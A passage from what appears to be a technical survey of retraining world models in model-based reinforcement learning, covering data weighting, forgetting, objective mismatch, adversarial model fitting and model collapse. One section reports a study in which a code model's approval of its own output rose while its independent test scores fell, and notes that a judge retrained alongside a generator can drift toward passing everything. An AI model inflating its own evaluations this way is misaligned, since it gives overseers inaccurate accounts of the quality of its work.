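The simplest refit discards the old transitions and trains on the new ones. Accumulation trains on everything the loop has recorded. Fröhlich, Zeilinger and colleagues (2021), in *On-Policy Model Errors in Reinforcement Learning*, treat it as the general recipe for learning with a world model. A designer can also mix new data with a fixed base set, as VLAW, a robot system covered later, does. One loss covers all of these:

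$$L(\theta) = w\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{new}} \ell_\theta \;+\; (1-w)\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{old}} \ell_\theta, \qquad \ell_\theta = -\log \hat{P}_\theta(s'\mid s,a).$$

Here $n$ and $N$ are the numbers of new and old transitions, and $w$ is the weight on the new ones. Replacement sets $w=1$. Accumulation sets $w=n/(n+N)$, so that every transition counts equally. With 1,000 new transitions and 99,000 old ones, accumulation gives the new data a weight of 0.01. Raising $w$ to 0.5 makes each new transition count as much as 99 old ones.

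If the model class contains the true environment and both datasets are large, any $w$ between 0 and 1 leads to the same model. The weight matters when no model in the class is right everywhere. For example, the floor-crossing robot's model predicts reward as a straight line in speed. Suppose the old data come from the robot that mostly went slowly and the new data from the one that mostly went fast, in the same proportions as before.

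| Weight on new data | Slow (true reward 1) | Medium (true reward 0) | Fast (true reward 1.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.95 | 1.37 |

Training on an equal mixture of the old and new data gives good predictions at both common speeds and moves the error to the medium speed, which is rare in both datasets. Training only on the new data makes the prediction for slow crossings badly wrong, though it was nearly right before.

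Old data should sometimes get less weight because the environment has changed. If the robot's wheels wear down, data from its early crossings no longer describe how it moves, but retraining on all the accumulated data still fits the model to them.

### Forgetting

A neural network uses the same parameters for all its predictions, so training on new data alone can destroy what it learned from old data. *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets* (Nijjer, 2026) measured this with DreamerV3 on small grid-world puzzles. An agent scored 0.96 on one puzzle, then trained on a second without access to its old data. In three runs, its score on the first puzzle fell to 0.00, 0.27 and 0.12.

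Nijjer then trained agents on four puzzles in sequence and kept every transition. The agents retained three of the puzzles, but on the other, which involves crossing a room, their scores fell to 0.35, 0.51 and 0.25, against a pass mark of 0.6. The forgetting was in the policy rather than the world model, whose ability to tell rewarded steps from unrewarded ones on that puzzle was still between 99% and 106% of what it had been when the agent first learned it.

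Nijjer froze the world model and retrained the policy on a lost skill in imagined rollouts, with no new real data. Ordinary reinforcement learning did not recover the skill in any of three runs, but imitating the best quarter of the imagined rollouts recovered it in all three. When the agent practised old puzzles this way throughout training, it passed all four puzzles in every run. These results come from three runs on toy puzzles, but they show that an agent can recover a lost skill without refitting the world model.

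Refitting the world model can also make an unchanged policy fail. When Nijjer froze the policy after the first puzzle and kept training the world model, the score on that puzzle fell to nearly zero. The policy acts on the world model's compact code for each situation, and the training had changed that code.

Keeping all past data takes a lot of storage when the data are images. *The Effectiveness of World Models for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Kessler, Ostaszewski and colleagues, 2022) compared rules for selecting which old experiences to replay, and the best combination outperformed earlier methods that don't need to be told which task they are on. *Augmenting Replay in World Models for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that a much smaller, specially constructed buffer can also reduce forgetting.

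### Overfitting to the latest batch

In the example with 1,000 new transitions and a weight of 0.5, half of every training batch comes from 1% of the data. The network trains on each new transition so often that it can memorise accidents, such as a sensor glitch, and predict that they will recur. The new transitions also cover a narrow range of behaviour, because they all come from one policy.

In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Lambert, Amos and colleagues trained models on data from an agent balancing a pole on a moving cart. As training continued, the models' error over the full range of states rose rapidly. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) argues that such overfitting is often tolerable when the agent has a single task, but not when the environment changes.

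Retraining on all the data collected so far is less prone to overfitting, but it is slow to correct errors. If the policy exploits a flaw in the model and the next round of collection adds ten transitions that expose it, they have only a ten-thousandth of the weight in the loss on a dataset of 100,000. A large network may fit them anyway, but one with limited capacity probably won't. Raising their weight corrects the flaw sooner but increases the risk of overfitting.

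### Objective mismatch

Under all these choices, the world model is still trained to minimise average prediction error, which doesn't include reward, while the policy is trained to maximise reward. Lambert and colleagues call this objective mismatch. An error that changes no decision counts as much in the average as an error of the same size that makes a robot fall down the stairs.

Lambert and colleagues trained 1,000 models of the cart and pole and 2,400 of a simulated running cheetah, and compared each model's likelihood (the probability it gave to recorded next states) with the reward its planner earned. Higher likelihood on data from expert behaviour tended to go with higher reward, but there was no clear trend when likelihood was measured on data spread over the whole state space.

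They also altered a good model, which earned a reward of 176 on the cart-pole task, where expert runs earn more than 179. They adjusted only its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, to lower the reward without lowering the likelihood. The reward fell to 98, while the likelihood improved slightly, so an ordinary refit, which maximizes likelihood, would have favored the altered model.

Their remedy multiplies each transition's loss by a weight that shrinks exponentially with its distance from the best trajectory. On the cart-pole task, this helped with small datasets but made results more variable with large ones. Restricting the data too closely to the best trajectory also hurt, because the model was then unreliable after even slight deviations. The method also needs the best trajectory in advance, which is what the loop is meant to find.

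Researchers disagree about how much the mismatch matters. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) cites work in which further gains in model accuracy improve the policy's performance less and less. It also cites a Bayesian argument that learning from single transitions is optimal in theory, because they contain everything that planning needs. These positions are compatible if the problem comes from limited models and limited data, which are usual in a retraining loop.

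*Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021) removes the mismatch between the model's and the policy's objectives by training both on a lower bound on the real return, so improving either raises the bound. A method loosely based on this objective was competitive with earlier methods and better on some tasks where exploration is hard. Other researchers keep the two objectives separate and change how the model is fitted or used.

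### Training on the model's own mistakes

Talvitie (2017), in *Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, starts from a model that cannot be perfect. In his test game, a spaceship fires at three targets, each with a moving bullseye. The model's only input is the current screen, which doesn't show which way a bullseye is moving, so the model soon generates a screen that the game would never produce. It was not trained on such screens, so its next prediction is worse, and within a few steps whole targets vanish. This happens even to the model with the lowest possible one-step error.

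Talvitie's method trains the model to recover:

1. Start the real game and the model in the same state.
2. Run the same actions in both, so that the game passes through real states $s$ and the model through its own states $z$.
3. Where the standard refit would train on $(s, a, s')$, train on $(z, a, s')$: the model's flawed state is the input, and the real next state is the target.

The method assumes the environment is deterministic. If a fair coin lands heads in the real environment and tails in the model, both outcomes are legitimate, but the method would train the model to turn tails into heads. Talvitie's guarantee also assumes the actions in rollouts don't depend on the state, which excludes most policies trained in imagination.

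In the experiment, the agent planned each move with 50 random rollouts of 15 steps, and Talvitie averaged the results over 50 trials. When the bullseyes moved, the self-correcting model supported a good policy, while standard training produced a useless model. When they stood still and a perfect model was possible, standard training did better.

He also found a feedback loop inside the refit. His guarantee requires a separate model for each step of a rollout. When he used one model for all steps, performance first rose and then collapsed as the training rollouts grew longer, even though the model class contained a perfect model. If a target is missing from the model's predicted screen but present in the real next screen, the model learns in the refit that targets appear from nowhere. This makes its later rollouts worse, and those rollouts are the inputs to the next refit. Shorter training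 rollouts reduced the problem.

The method can correct errors only where the real environment supplies targets. Half of the training rollouts start from states the current policy visits, and nearly all the others depend on an "exploration distribution" that the designer must supply. Talvitie generated it by following the optimal policy. A loop that had such data would have no blind spots along the best route.

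### Patching predictions with recorded steps

Fröhlich and colleagues leave the refit alone and correct the model's output. Their reasoning begins with a bound on how much a new policy $\pi_{n+1}$ really improves on the old one:

$$J(\pi_{n+1}) - J(\pi_n) \;\ge\; \hat{J}(\pi_{n+1}) - \hat{J}(\pi_n) \;-\; \big|J(\pi_{n+1}) - \hat{J}(\pi_{n+1})\big| \;-\; \big|J(\pi_n) - \hat{J}(\pi_n)\big|.$$

The improvement in the model carries over to reality if the model's errors for both policies are small. The last term concerns the old policy, whose real transitions are already on record, so there is no need to rely on the model for it. If the recorded step went from $\hat{s}_t$ to $\hat{s}_{t+1}$ under action $\hat{a}_t$, and $f$ is the model's average prediction, the corrected prediction is

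$$s_{t+1} = \hat{s}_{t+1} + f(s_t,a_t) - f(\hat{s}_t,\hat{a}_t).$$

Suppose a motor command of 1.0 moved a robot 10 cm, but the model predicts 8 cm. For a command of 1.2, the model predicts 9.6 cm. The corrected prediction adds the difference between the model's two predictions to the observed distance, giving 10 + (9.6 − 8) = 11.6 cm. If distance is proportional to the command, the true distance is 12 cm. For the recorded command of 1.0, the corrected prediction is the observed 10 cm.

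If the policy is deterministic, the error for the old policy shrinks to zero as recorded runs accumulate, however poor the model is. The method also assumes that the agent observes the full state and that randomness varies little between states.

Fröhlich and colleagues compared the corrected model with a modified version of Janner and colleagues' method on four simulated control tasks, each in two physics simulators, with ten runs per setting. The difference was marginal in MuJoCo. In PyBullet, where starting positions vary much more, the corrected model led to good policies, while the modified method learned little or nothing. The modified method also failed to balance a pole when the researchers described its angle by a sine and cosine. The corrected model succeeded whether or not they described the angle this way.

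The correction cannot help in regions the policy never visits, because it relies on recorded steps, and none exist there. Fröhlich and colleagues say the method suits policies that change slowly and is unsuitable for global exploration. It could therefore make a loop more stable without making it less likely to settle on a poor solution.

### Fitting the model against an error-seeking policy

*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, by Dann, Mansour and Mohri, replaces the average with a worst case:

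$$\min_{\hat{P}}\;\max_{\pi}\;\big|J(\pi) - \hat{J}(\pi)\big|.$$

This is a zero-sum game in which one player chooses the policy with the largest gap between its real and modelled return, and the other adjusts the model to shrink that gap. A model that ignores the static on a television can still reduce the gap to zero, because the static doesn't affect any policy's return.

Searching over all policies is expensive, so the practical algorithm uses a second network, the critic:

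1. The critic trains to give high scores to real next states and low scores to predicted ones.
2. The world model trains to raise the critic's scores for its predictions.
3. A collecting policy trains on a reward equal to the critic's estimate of the model's error.
4. That policy acts in the real environment, and its transitions join the next refit.

The error here is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn the predicted distribution into the real one. A one-millimetre mistake counts as small under this distance, unlike under total variation. If returns in the model vary smoothly with the state, the largest gap in return is at most a constant times the highest total error that any policy can accumulate. As with WAKER, this is only an upper bound, so a large error does not imply a large gap in return.

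Moving from policies to a critic also gives up part of the original idea. Dann, Mansour and Mohri acknowledge that the critic measures local error whether or not it matters for reward. If the model class cannot represent television static, the noisy-TV problem returns.

The algorithm was first tested on five simulated control tasks, with initial data that contained few transitions from difficult regions such as ground contact. Compared with a standard model, it cut the error in those regions by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20. On the pendulum task, the error there fell from 0.178 to 0.081, while the average error rose from 0.055 to 0.076. However, the standard model trained only on the initial data, while the new method also received fresh samples from the difficult regions, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the fitting method and how much from the new data.

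The second test gave both methods a million real steps and then trained a new policy entirely in each finished model. On four control tasks, averaged over five runs, policies from the new method came close to the best possible return, while those from the standard model failed on three. The standard method collected its data with a reward-seeking policy, so here too the two models learned from different transitions.

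The loop can reach a region that the task policy avoids, because the collecting policy earns reward for going where the model is wrong. But it reaches the region only if the critic's estimate is high there, and without data from the region the critic can miss an error, just as an ensemble can. In the first test, the algorithm could sample any state directly, which a physical robot can't do.

### Fitting the model to be pessimistic

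Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, also set model and policy against each other, but with a different aim. Their agent has a fixed dataset and cannot collect more. The policy maximises its return in the worst model that the data still allow:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\hat{P}\in\Phi}\;\hat{J}_{\hat{P}}(\pi),$$

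where $\Phi$ contains every model whose average Kullback-Leibler divergence from the standard fit, measured on the dataset, is at most $\epsilon$. Each model update lowers the policy's return, within that limit. Each policy update takes account of how the model will respond.

The guarantee assumes that $\Phi$ contains the true environment and that the data cover the states a good policy would visit. The tests used 12 standard offline datasets of simulated robots, with noise added to the robots' movements only after training. On a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 an expert, the method averaged 77.7, and the best of the eight other methods averaged 70.7. On the nine tasks that also had a comparison without noise, the method scored 92.8 without noise and 93.4 with it, while the score of that same competing method fell from 95.9 to 85.3. The method also had the lowest average error on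 three simulated tasks from nuclear fusion control. Each result comes from three runs.

Chen and colleagues' method makes the policy more robust but does not make the model more accurate, and it cannot correct an error where there are no data. The limit on $\Phi$ applies to an average over the dataset, so it does not directly restrict the model elsewhere. In the two-route example, a robot that had never taken route B could face a model in which B always fails. In a loop, the method would therefore have the same drawback as an uncertainty penalty.

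### Reweighting rare data, and when it fails

Reweighting also appears in work on video models. Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues examine why a world model that produces convincing video can still lead a planner to bad actions. They bound the planner's regret by the product of two factors, the model's error in predicting how well actions turn out and a measure of how thinly the data cover the actions being compared, plus a term for the planner's own caution. Neither factor depends on video quality.

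On simulated tabletop clips, a standard measure of image quality was unrelated to regret among the decisions of any one model. The 22% of decisions whose videos scored best on this measure had an average regret of 0.49, compared with 0.26 for the rest.

Their remedy, CURE, computes a certificate from the training data. For each fixed action $b$ it is

$$\text{Cert}_b \;=\; \mathbb{E}\big[\hat{u}_\pi(x) - \hat{u}(x,b)\big] \;-\; \hat{\varepsilon}\,\lVert \hat{\alpha}_b - \hat{\alpha}_\pi \rVert .$$

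The first term is the predicted gain from following the planner $\pi$ instead of always taking $b$, averaged over scenes $x$. The second term subtracts the gain that model error ($\hat{\varepsilon}$) and sparse data could account for. Each $\hat{\alpha}$ is the probability of an action under the planner, or under the rule "always take $b$", divided by its frequency in the data, so it is large for rarely recorded actions. The model passes if no certificate falls below a small tolerance. On the same tabletop clips, decisions that passed a per-scene version of this test had an average regret of 0.06, compared with 0.38 for the rest.

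CURE uses the certificate to choose a fix:

1. It trains a standard model, a reweighted one, and one reweighted further towards the actions the planner prefers, and certifies each.
2. If none passes and the data lack actions that matter, it collects clips of those actions and retrains.
3. Otherwise it keeps the model with the largest margin.
4. When the best actions in a scene are too close to tell apart, it generates more imagined rollouts of them.

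Reweighting multiplies the loss on each clip by the share its action would have if all actions were equally common, divided by the action's actual share, up to a cap. If there are ten possible actions and one appears in 1% of clips, each of its clips counts ten times. Reweighting can't help with an action that appears in no clip, because there is no loss to multiply.

The experiments varied how many clips departed from a default action. The table gives regret averaged over four sets of tasks, where 0 is the regret of the best available action and 1 is that of a random action.

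| Method | 0.5% of clips depart | 5% depart | 25% depart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 0.693 | 0.257 | 0.126 |
| Reweighting only | 0.626 | 0.253 | 0.173 |
| More rollouts only | 0.646 | 0.240 | 0.115 |
| New clips only | 0.436 | 0.257 | 0.126 |
| CURE | 0.385 | 0.178 | 0.107 |

Where data were scarcest, collecting 300 new clips helped far more than reweighting. CURE called for no new clips at the other two levels, so its results there match the standard model's. On the tabletop simulation, reweighting cut regret from 0.25 to 0.17 when 5% of clips departed from the default, and weighting towards the planner's choices cut it to 0.14. At 0.5%, regret stayed between 0.72 and 0.73 for all three models. Reweighting helped even at 0.5% in a simulated ball-kicking task and on real robot video. In a block-pushing task, it increased regret at the two higher levels, and CURE kept the standard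 model there.

CURE can correct an error in a region its data don't cover, but only by executing the missing actions, which must be few enough to list. The certificate compares the planner only with policies that always take the same action, so a planner whose model passes may still not choose the best action for each scene. In the tests on real video, the researchers could not execute actions that the recorded robot had not taken, so a separate model scored the outcomes of those actions.

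## Does model collapse occur in agent loops?

In model collapse, generative models degrade because they train on their predecessors' outputs. Researchers have produced this in models of text, images, code and molecules. Agent loops are similar in that each world model influences its successor's training data. The standard loop doesn't meet the conditions that those results depend on, but some variants do.

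### Experiments with text, images and molecules

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, fine-tuned a small language model on real text, had it continue every passage to produce an artificial dataset of the same size, and trained the next model on that dataset. Training on the real text cut the first model's perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words it has to choose between, from 115 to 34. Later generations trained only on generated text still learned part of the task but did worse than the first model. When each generation also received a random 10% of the original text, performance dropped only slightly.

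Shumailov and colleagues distinguish early collapse, in which rare cases disappear, from late collapse, in which the outputs lose most of their variety and barely resemble the original data. They attribute collapse to finite samples, a model class too limited for the data, and flaws in the training procedure. Finite samples alone are enough to cause collapse. A sample of 100 misses a 1-in-200 event 61% of the time. A model that fits this sample exactly gives the event a probability of zero, so no later generation can produce it.

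Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, compared three kinds of loop, mostly with image generators.

| Loop | Training data for each generation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fully synthetic | Only outputs of earlier models | Quality or variety fell within five generations |
| Synthetic augmentation | A fixed real dataset plus earlier outputs | The same decline, but slower |
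| Fresh data | New real data plus earlier outputs | No progressive decline if there was enough real data |

In the fully synthetic loop, generated handwritten digits became illegible by the tenth generation. When sampling favoured typical outputs over unusual ones, the digits stayed legible, but each numeral ended up with only one style. In the fresh-data loop, the models' error settled at a level that depended on the amounts of real and synthetic data and on how outputs were sampled, but not on the quality of the first model. A modest amount of synthetic data helped because it carried information from real data that earlier generations had seen.

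Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argued that most model collapse experiments replace the old data in every generation, whereas real datasets usually grow. They trained small language models on simple stories. Test error rose when each generation's output replaced the previous data, and stayed level or fell when the output was added to all the earlier data. To test whether having more data explained part of the benefit, they also grew a purely synthetic dataset to the same size. The models still got worse, though more slowly. The "real" stories had been written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the protection came from a fixed source outside the chain and did not depend on human authorship.

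The same contrast appeared over eight generations of a model that generates the shapes of molecules. Image autoencoders, trained on photographs of faces, were a partial exception. Accumulating data greatly slowed their decline, but test error still rose slowly, and details such as glasses disappeared from the generated faces.

Alemohammad and colleagues' augmentation loop also kept all the real data and let the synthetic pool grow, yet its images got worse. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because over a few generations an error rising towards a ceiling looks much like one that will rise forever, and because the two groups used different kinds of model.

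### A Gaussian refitted to its own samples

The simplest case of collapse needs only a bell curve. Fit a Gaussian to $n$ samples by maximum likelihood, draw $n$ new samples from the fitted curve, fit again, and repeat. Maximum likelihood measures the spread of the samples around their own average, which always lies closer to them than the true mean does. It therefore underestimates the variance slightly:

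$$\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma_{t+1}^2 \mid \sigma_t^2\big] = \Big(1-\frac{1}{n}\Big)\,\sigma_t^2 .$$

With $n=100$, each generation keeps 99% of the variance on average, and after 100 generations about 37% is left. *Improving Fairness and Mitigating MADness in Generative Models* (2024) shows this kind of decline for maximum-likelihood fits of several common distributions.

The mean also drifts, because each sample's average differs slightly from the current mean. After 100 generations, its expected squared distance from the true mean is 63% of the original variance, the same amount that the curve has lost. In the long run the model puts all its probability on one point, which varies from run to run as much as a single draw from the original distribution would. *A theoretical basis for model collapse in recursive training* (Borkar, 2025) proves more generally that, without fresh data, a chain of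 exactly fitted models converges to a single random point.

Removing the bias doesn't prevent the variance from shrinking. An unbiased estimate divides by 99 instead of 100, so the average variance over many runs stays at its original value. But a few runs in which the variance grows raise that average, and the median run keeps only about 36% of its variance after 100 generations, compared with about 13% under maximum likelihood. Shumailov and colleagues' main theorem and a similar result from Alemohammad and colleagues show that, in the unbiased case, the variance shrinks to zero with probability one when the sample size is fixed.

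Favouring typical outputs speeds up the collapse. If each generation draws its samples with 10% less variance than the fitted curve has, the average variance falls to 10% of the original after 20 generations, compared with 82% without that reduction. Lowering a world model's temperature also reduces the variance of its samples. In the Doom experiment, the model at its lowest temperature never produced a fireball, so adding its rollouts to the training data would make the next model underestimate how often fireballs occur.

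The table gives the Gaussian's average remaining variance, as a share of the original, under four ways of choosing the data. Every chain starts with 100 real samples.

| Data for each refit | 10 generations | 100 generations | 1,000 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 samples from the previous model | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| Samples from the previous model only, 100 more each time | 97% | 95% | 93% |
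| 100 new samples added to all earlier data | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| 90 samples from the previous model and 10 fresh real ones | 96% | 95% | 95% |

Generation $i$ loses one part in 100 in the first row, one part in $100i$ in the second, and one part in $100i^2$ in the third. The total loss stays below a fixed limit as the chain grows only in the third case. Gerstgrasser and colleagues find the same pattern in a chain of linear regressions. The error grows in proportion to the number of generations if each dataset is replaced with one of the same size, grows logarithmically if each synthetic dataset is replaced with a larger one, and stays below a fixed limit if data accumulate. *Context Collapse* (Ott, 2025), a master's thesis, shows that such results for Gaussians and linear regression hold for almost every individual run, not only on average.

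The last row illustrates Borkar's other theorem. If a fixed share of each sample is fresh, however small, the chain never collapses to a point. Its models keep fluctuating, and their average is the true distribution. Borkar calls this degeneration rather than collapse, because any single model is still noisier than reality. If one sample in 100 were fresh, instead of ten, the Gaussian would settle at about 66% of its original variance. Borkar's proof assumes that each model fits its data exactly, which neural networks don't do.

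Han, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters*, propose training a network to select the synthetic data so that samples need not keep growing. They claim this works with constant sample sizes, but their proof assumes that the sampling noise shrinks to zero, which requires the samples to grow, however slowly. The filter also brings in outside information, because it learns from examples that a person or a machine has labelled as good.

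### Several meanings of collapse

Whether the last two rows count as collapse depends on the definition, which researchers don't agree on. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) makes this point, citing Schaeffer and colleagues' *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025). For Alemohammad and colleagues, a chain fails if its expected distance from the real data grows over generations. Gerstgrasser and colleagues define collapse as error that grows without limit, however slowly. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* instead examines whether a single chain will almost certainly end up some distance from the truth, because a developer trains one sequence of models and never sees the average over many.

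*Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024) distinguishes mitigating model collapse, where performance levels off below that of the first model, from preventing it. By that definition, accumulating data only mitigates collapse in the Gaussian example, where performance levels off at 98%, compared with 99% for the first model. The distinction matters little for a Gaussian, but a robot's world model that settled slightly below its first version would not justify a hundred rounds of work.

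Schaeffer and colleagues add that most discussions leave out the timescale. In a simple model where each generation copies the frequencies in a finite sample, the expected number of generations before total collapse grows in proportion to the sample size. They conclude that, if this model is taken at face value, total collapse poses virtually no present threat, though rare cases disappear sooner. However, *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) cites studies in which increasing the size of the model and the dataset made collapse worse.

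### Where the standard loop differs

In a standard agent loop, the world model learns to predict next states produced by the real environment. Suppose a robot pushes a block with a fixed command, and the block's final position varies with a standard deviation of 2 cm. If each round refits a Gaussian to 100 new real pushes, the model's variance is on average 99% of the true variance in both the first round and the hundredth. The underestimate doesn't compound, because no model trains on an earlier model's output. If the loop keeps all its data, the average rises to 99.99% by the hundredth round.

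Synthetic data do enter the loop, but they train only the policy, and the environment still determines what happens wherever the policy goes. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyzes the general case in which many models learn from one another's outputs. Across a wide range of settings, a model collapses only if some path of training data leads to it from a model that has no stable source of its own. A model can train entirely on synthetic data without collapsing if the model that generated the data learned only from stable sources. On this account, compressing a large world model into a small one by training on its rollouts is harmless in principle if the large one learned from real transitions.

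Many experiments with agent loops run in physics simulators. Alemohammad and colleagues don't count physics-based simulation as synthetic data, and the theory gives a reason to agree. A simulator isn't retrained on its own output, so its errors stay the same from round to round.

World models that predict a compact code, such as Dreamer, are a less clear case. The code comes from a real image, but the model's own network computes it. If nothing forced the code to retain information about the image, the network could assign the same code to every image and predict it perfectly. This failure, usually called representation collapse, can happen within a single training run and does not depend on retraining over successive generations. Requiring the model to reconstruct the image from the code prevents it.

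### Rare events that the policy stops producing

Coverage can shrink in a standard loop. Suppose a robot that carries trays collects 1,000 fresh transitions each round, and 1% of them in the first round are slips on a wet floor. As the policy improves, the share of slips halves every round. The robot records on average 10 slips in the first round, 5 in the second and 2.5 in the third, and the total levels off at about 20 however many rounds it runs.

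From the eighth round on, the robot records a total of only 0.16 slips on average, so there is an 86% chance that it records none. By the hundredth round, a loop that keeps all its data has about 20 slips among 100,000 transitions, while one that trains only on the latest data has none. If the tray falls in half of all slips, an estimate of that rate from 20 slips has a standard error of 11 percentage points, and more rounds won't reduce it.

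Rare events also disappear in early model collapse, but for a different reason. In Schaeffer and colleagues' simple model, a 1% event survives for about 110 generations on average if each generation draws 1,000 samples from its predecessor. The robot's slips disappear from the data within a few rounds because its policy has learned to avoid them. The 20 records that remain are also accurate, whereas a collapsing model's errors enter its successors' training data.

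This loss of coverage often results from the agent succeeding at its task. It does harm when the robot moves to a new building or a planner considers a faster route across the wet floor. If the model then overestimates the danger, the loop can settle into a self-confirming equilibrium in which the robot avoids wet floors and so never collects the data that would correct the model.

Keeping old data helps against both problems. In the collapse experiments, it preserves a sample of the original distribution that every new model has to fit, and in the robot's case it preserves the records of slips.

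### Loops in which collapse can occur

The source of the training targets determines which results apply.

| Source of the target | Example | Risk over many rounds |
|---|---|---|
| The real environment | The standard loop | Coverage shrinks |
| The real environment, with an input state from the model | Talvitie's self-correcting refit | Distorted inputs, if the training rollouts are long |
| The world model itself | Imagined rollouts added to the model's own dataset | Collapse, unless real data hold the model in place |
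| Another learned model | Rewards or success labels from a vision model | Lasting bias, or drift if the labeller retrains on its own labels |
| Earlier video generators | A base model pretrained on generated video | Missing rare events |

A designer may add imagined rollouts to the world model's training data because real ones are scarce. If every round also adds fresh real transitions, the results for fresh data suggest a noisier model but no runaway decline. That conclusion applies only to regions the fresh data cover. Suppose 10% of the dataset is real, but all the real transitions come from the left-hand corridor, while the imagined rollouts also cover the right-hand corridor. For the right-hand corridor, the model then trains only on earlier predictions. The loop as a whole resembles the last row of the Gaussian table, but in that corridor it resembles the first. A designer should check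 the share of real data in each region as well as in the whole dataset.

An external check on the rollouts can reduce the danger. *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* lists earlier work in which fresh real data, or a verifier that selects the synthetic data, prevented degradation. *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training* (2024) studies loops that correct synthetic data before training on them, and tests them on images and human motion. Human motion is the closest of these cases to a world model because it is a sequence of body states over time, but a motion generator doesn't have to predict the effects of an agent's actions. None of these experiments retrained an action-conditioned world model on its own rollouts, so any estimate of how fast one would degrade has to come from other kinds of model.

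The second design uses a learned model to supply labels. A camera records what a robot did but not whether the result was good, so a vision model may label whether the shirt is folded. The next states in this data are real, but the rewards are a model's estimates. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (Song, Cai and Zhao, 2026) studied a similar arrangement with models that write programs. In each round, a model generated code, a filter chose 5,000 samples, and the model trained on them. Some filters applied fixed checks, such as whether the program compiles, while others used the model's own evaluation of its output.

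Every version ended below its starting point. The fixed checks kept the programs runnable and sometimes slowed the decline, but the model still drifted away from correct solutions. In the clearest failure, the model's approval of its own code rose while its scores on independent tests fell.

Song and colleagues describe a filter as a reweighting. If a model produces output $c$ with probability $p(c)$ and the filter accepts it with probability $r(c)$, the next model trains on

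$$q(c) = \frac{p(c)\,r(c)}{\sum_{c'} p(c')\,r(c')} .$$

Suppose 60% of the outputs are correct. A fixed test that passes every correct output and a fifth of the wrong ones yields training data that are 88% correct. A judge that passes everything yields data that are 60% correct, the same as with no filter, because a constant $r$ cancels out of the formula. A judge that is retrained along with the generator can move toward passing everything even if no one changes its instructions.

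It therefore matters whether the labeller in an agent loop stays fixed. A frozen labeller makes the same mistakes every round, and the policy may learn to exploit them, but the mistakes don't grow by themselves. A labeller retrained on its own labels can drift together with the policy. Software tasks, unlike folding shirts, can avoid this problem because running a program and recording its output gives a real transition, regardless of how any model judges the code.

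The third design fine-tunes a large video generator on an agent's transitions. If the generator was trained on web data, some of its training videos may have come from earlier generators. Alemohammad and colleagues found AI-generated pictures in LAION-5B, a dataset used to train well-known image models. Fine-tuning on real transitions can correct the model for situations the agent has recorded. For rare situations, such as a glass shattering, the world model depends on what the base model learned, and early collapse removes those cases. The full collapse results would apply only if each new base model trained largely on the output of the previous one.

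### Detecting decline before the scores fall

*Silent Collapse* (Zhang, 2026, preprint) warns that a model's range of predictions can shrink while its ordinary validation scores still look healthy. The paper studies language models that retrain on their own output, measuring the entropy of their predictions on a fixed set of examples. It records a hidden decline when entropy falls below half its starting value, and a visible collapse when perplexity exceeds five times its lowest value so far and does not recover. In five runs on simple stories, the hidden decline always came first, at a median of generation 4, compared with generation 6 for the visible collapse.

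Late detection also made repair harder. Zhang took checkpoints from one run and retrained them briefly on data that were 0.5% real. The checkpoint from generation 4 recovered to a perplexity of 57, and the one from generation 8 only to 124. With 10% real data and four times as many training steps, all the checkpoints recovered to perplexities between 37 and 41.

The evidence for the warning sign is weaker in the larger test, which used GPT-2, an older language model. Over the first two generations, perplexity improved from 30.9 to 23.0 while entropy fell by a quarter, which fits the idea of a hidden decline. But entropy didn't drop below half until generation 4, when perplexity had already doubled from its best value, so the threshold would have raised the alarm late. In a second run, which mixed in 10% real data, entropy fell below half at generation 2 but then recovered, and perplexity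 never rose above 34, so the alarm would have been false.

Zhang also proposes a controller that uses such signals to adjust how heavily the model trains on synthetic data. In the five runs on stories, it prevented collapse, but a constant mixture with the same average amount of synthetic data did slightly better, with a perplexity of 10.9 against 11.9. Zhang points out that nobody would know the right constant in advance.

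Entropy is hard to interpret in an agent loop, because a world model's predictions should become more certain as real data arrive. A more direct check is to compare the spread of the model's predictions with the spread of real outcomes held out from retraining. In the block-pushing example, a model that had kept only 37% of the variance would fail this check immediately. For the tray-carrying robot, the held-out set would need to include slips from the early rounds, before the policy learned to avoid them.

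## Guarantees for the policy when model and policy are updated in turn

Fresh real data can keep a world model from collapsing, but the policy trained in it may still be poor. Proofs about the loop establish one of three things: that it ends with a policy close to the best one, that each round's policy is at least as good as the last, or that the model is accurate on the data collected. None of these guarantees the others. A robot can improve its route through the left-hand corridor every round and never discover that the right-hand corridor is shorter. The model can be accurate on the collected data while the policy is poor, as happens at a self-confirming equilibrium. A loop that ends with a policy close to the best one may still produce a worse policy in some rounds, such as one that makes the robot fall down the stairs.

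### A model fitted once

Ross and Bagnell (2012) studied the final policy in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. "Agnostic" means they do not assume the model class contains the true environment. They begin with a method without a feedback loop, which draws states and actions from a fixed exploration distribution $\nu$, for example by recording an expert, and fits a model to the resulting real transitions. It then uses a known reward function to find a policy $\hat{\pi}$ that does well in the model.

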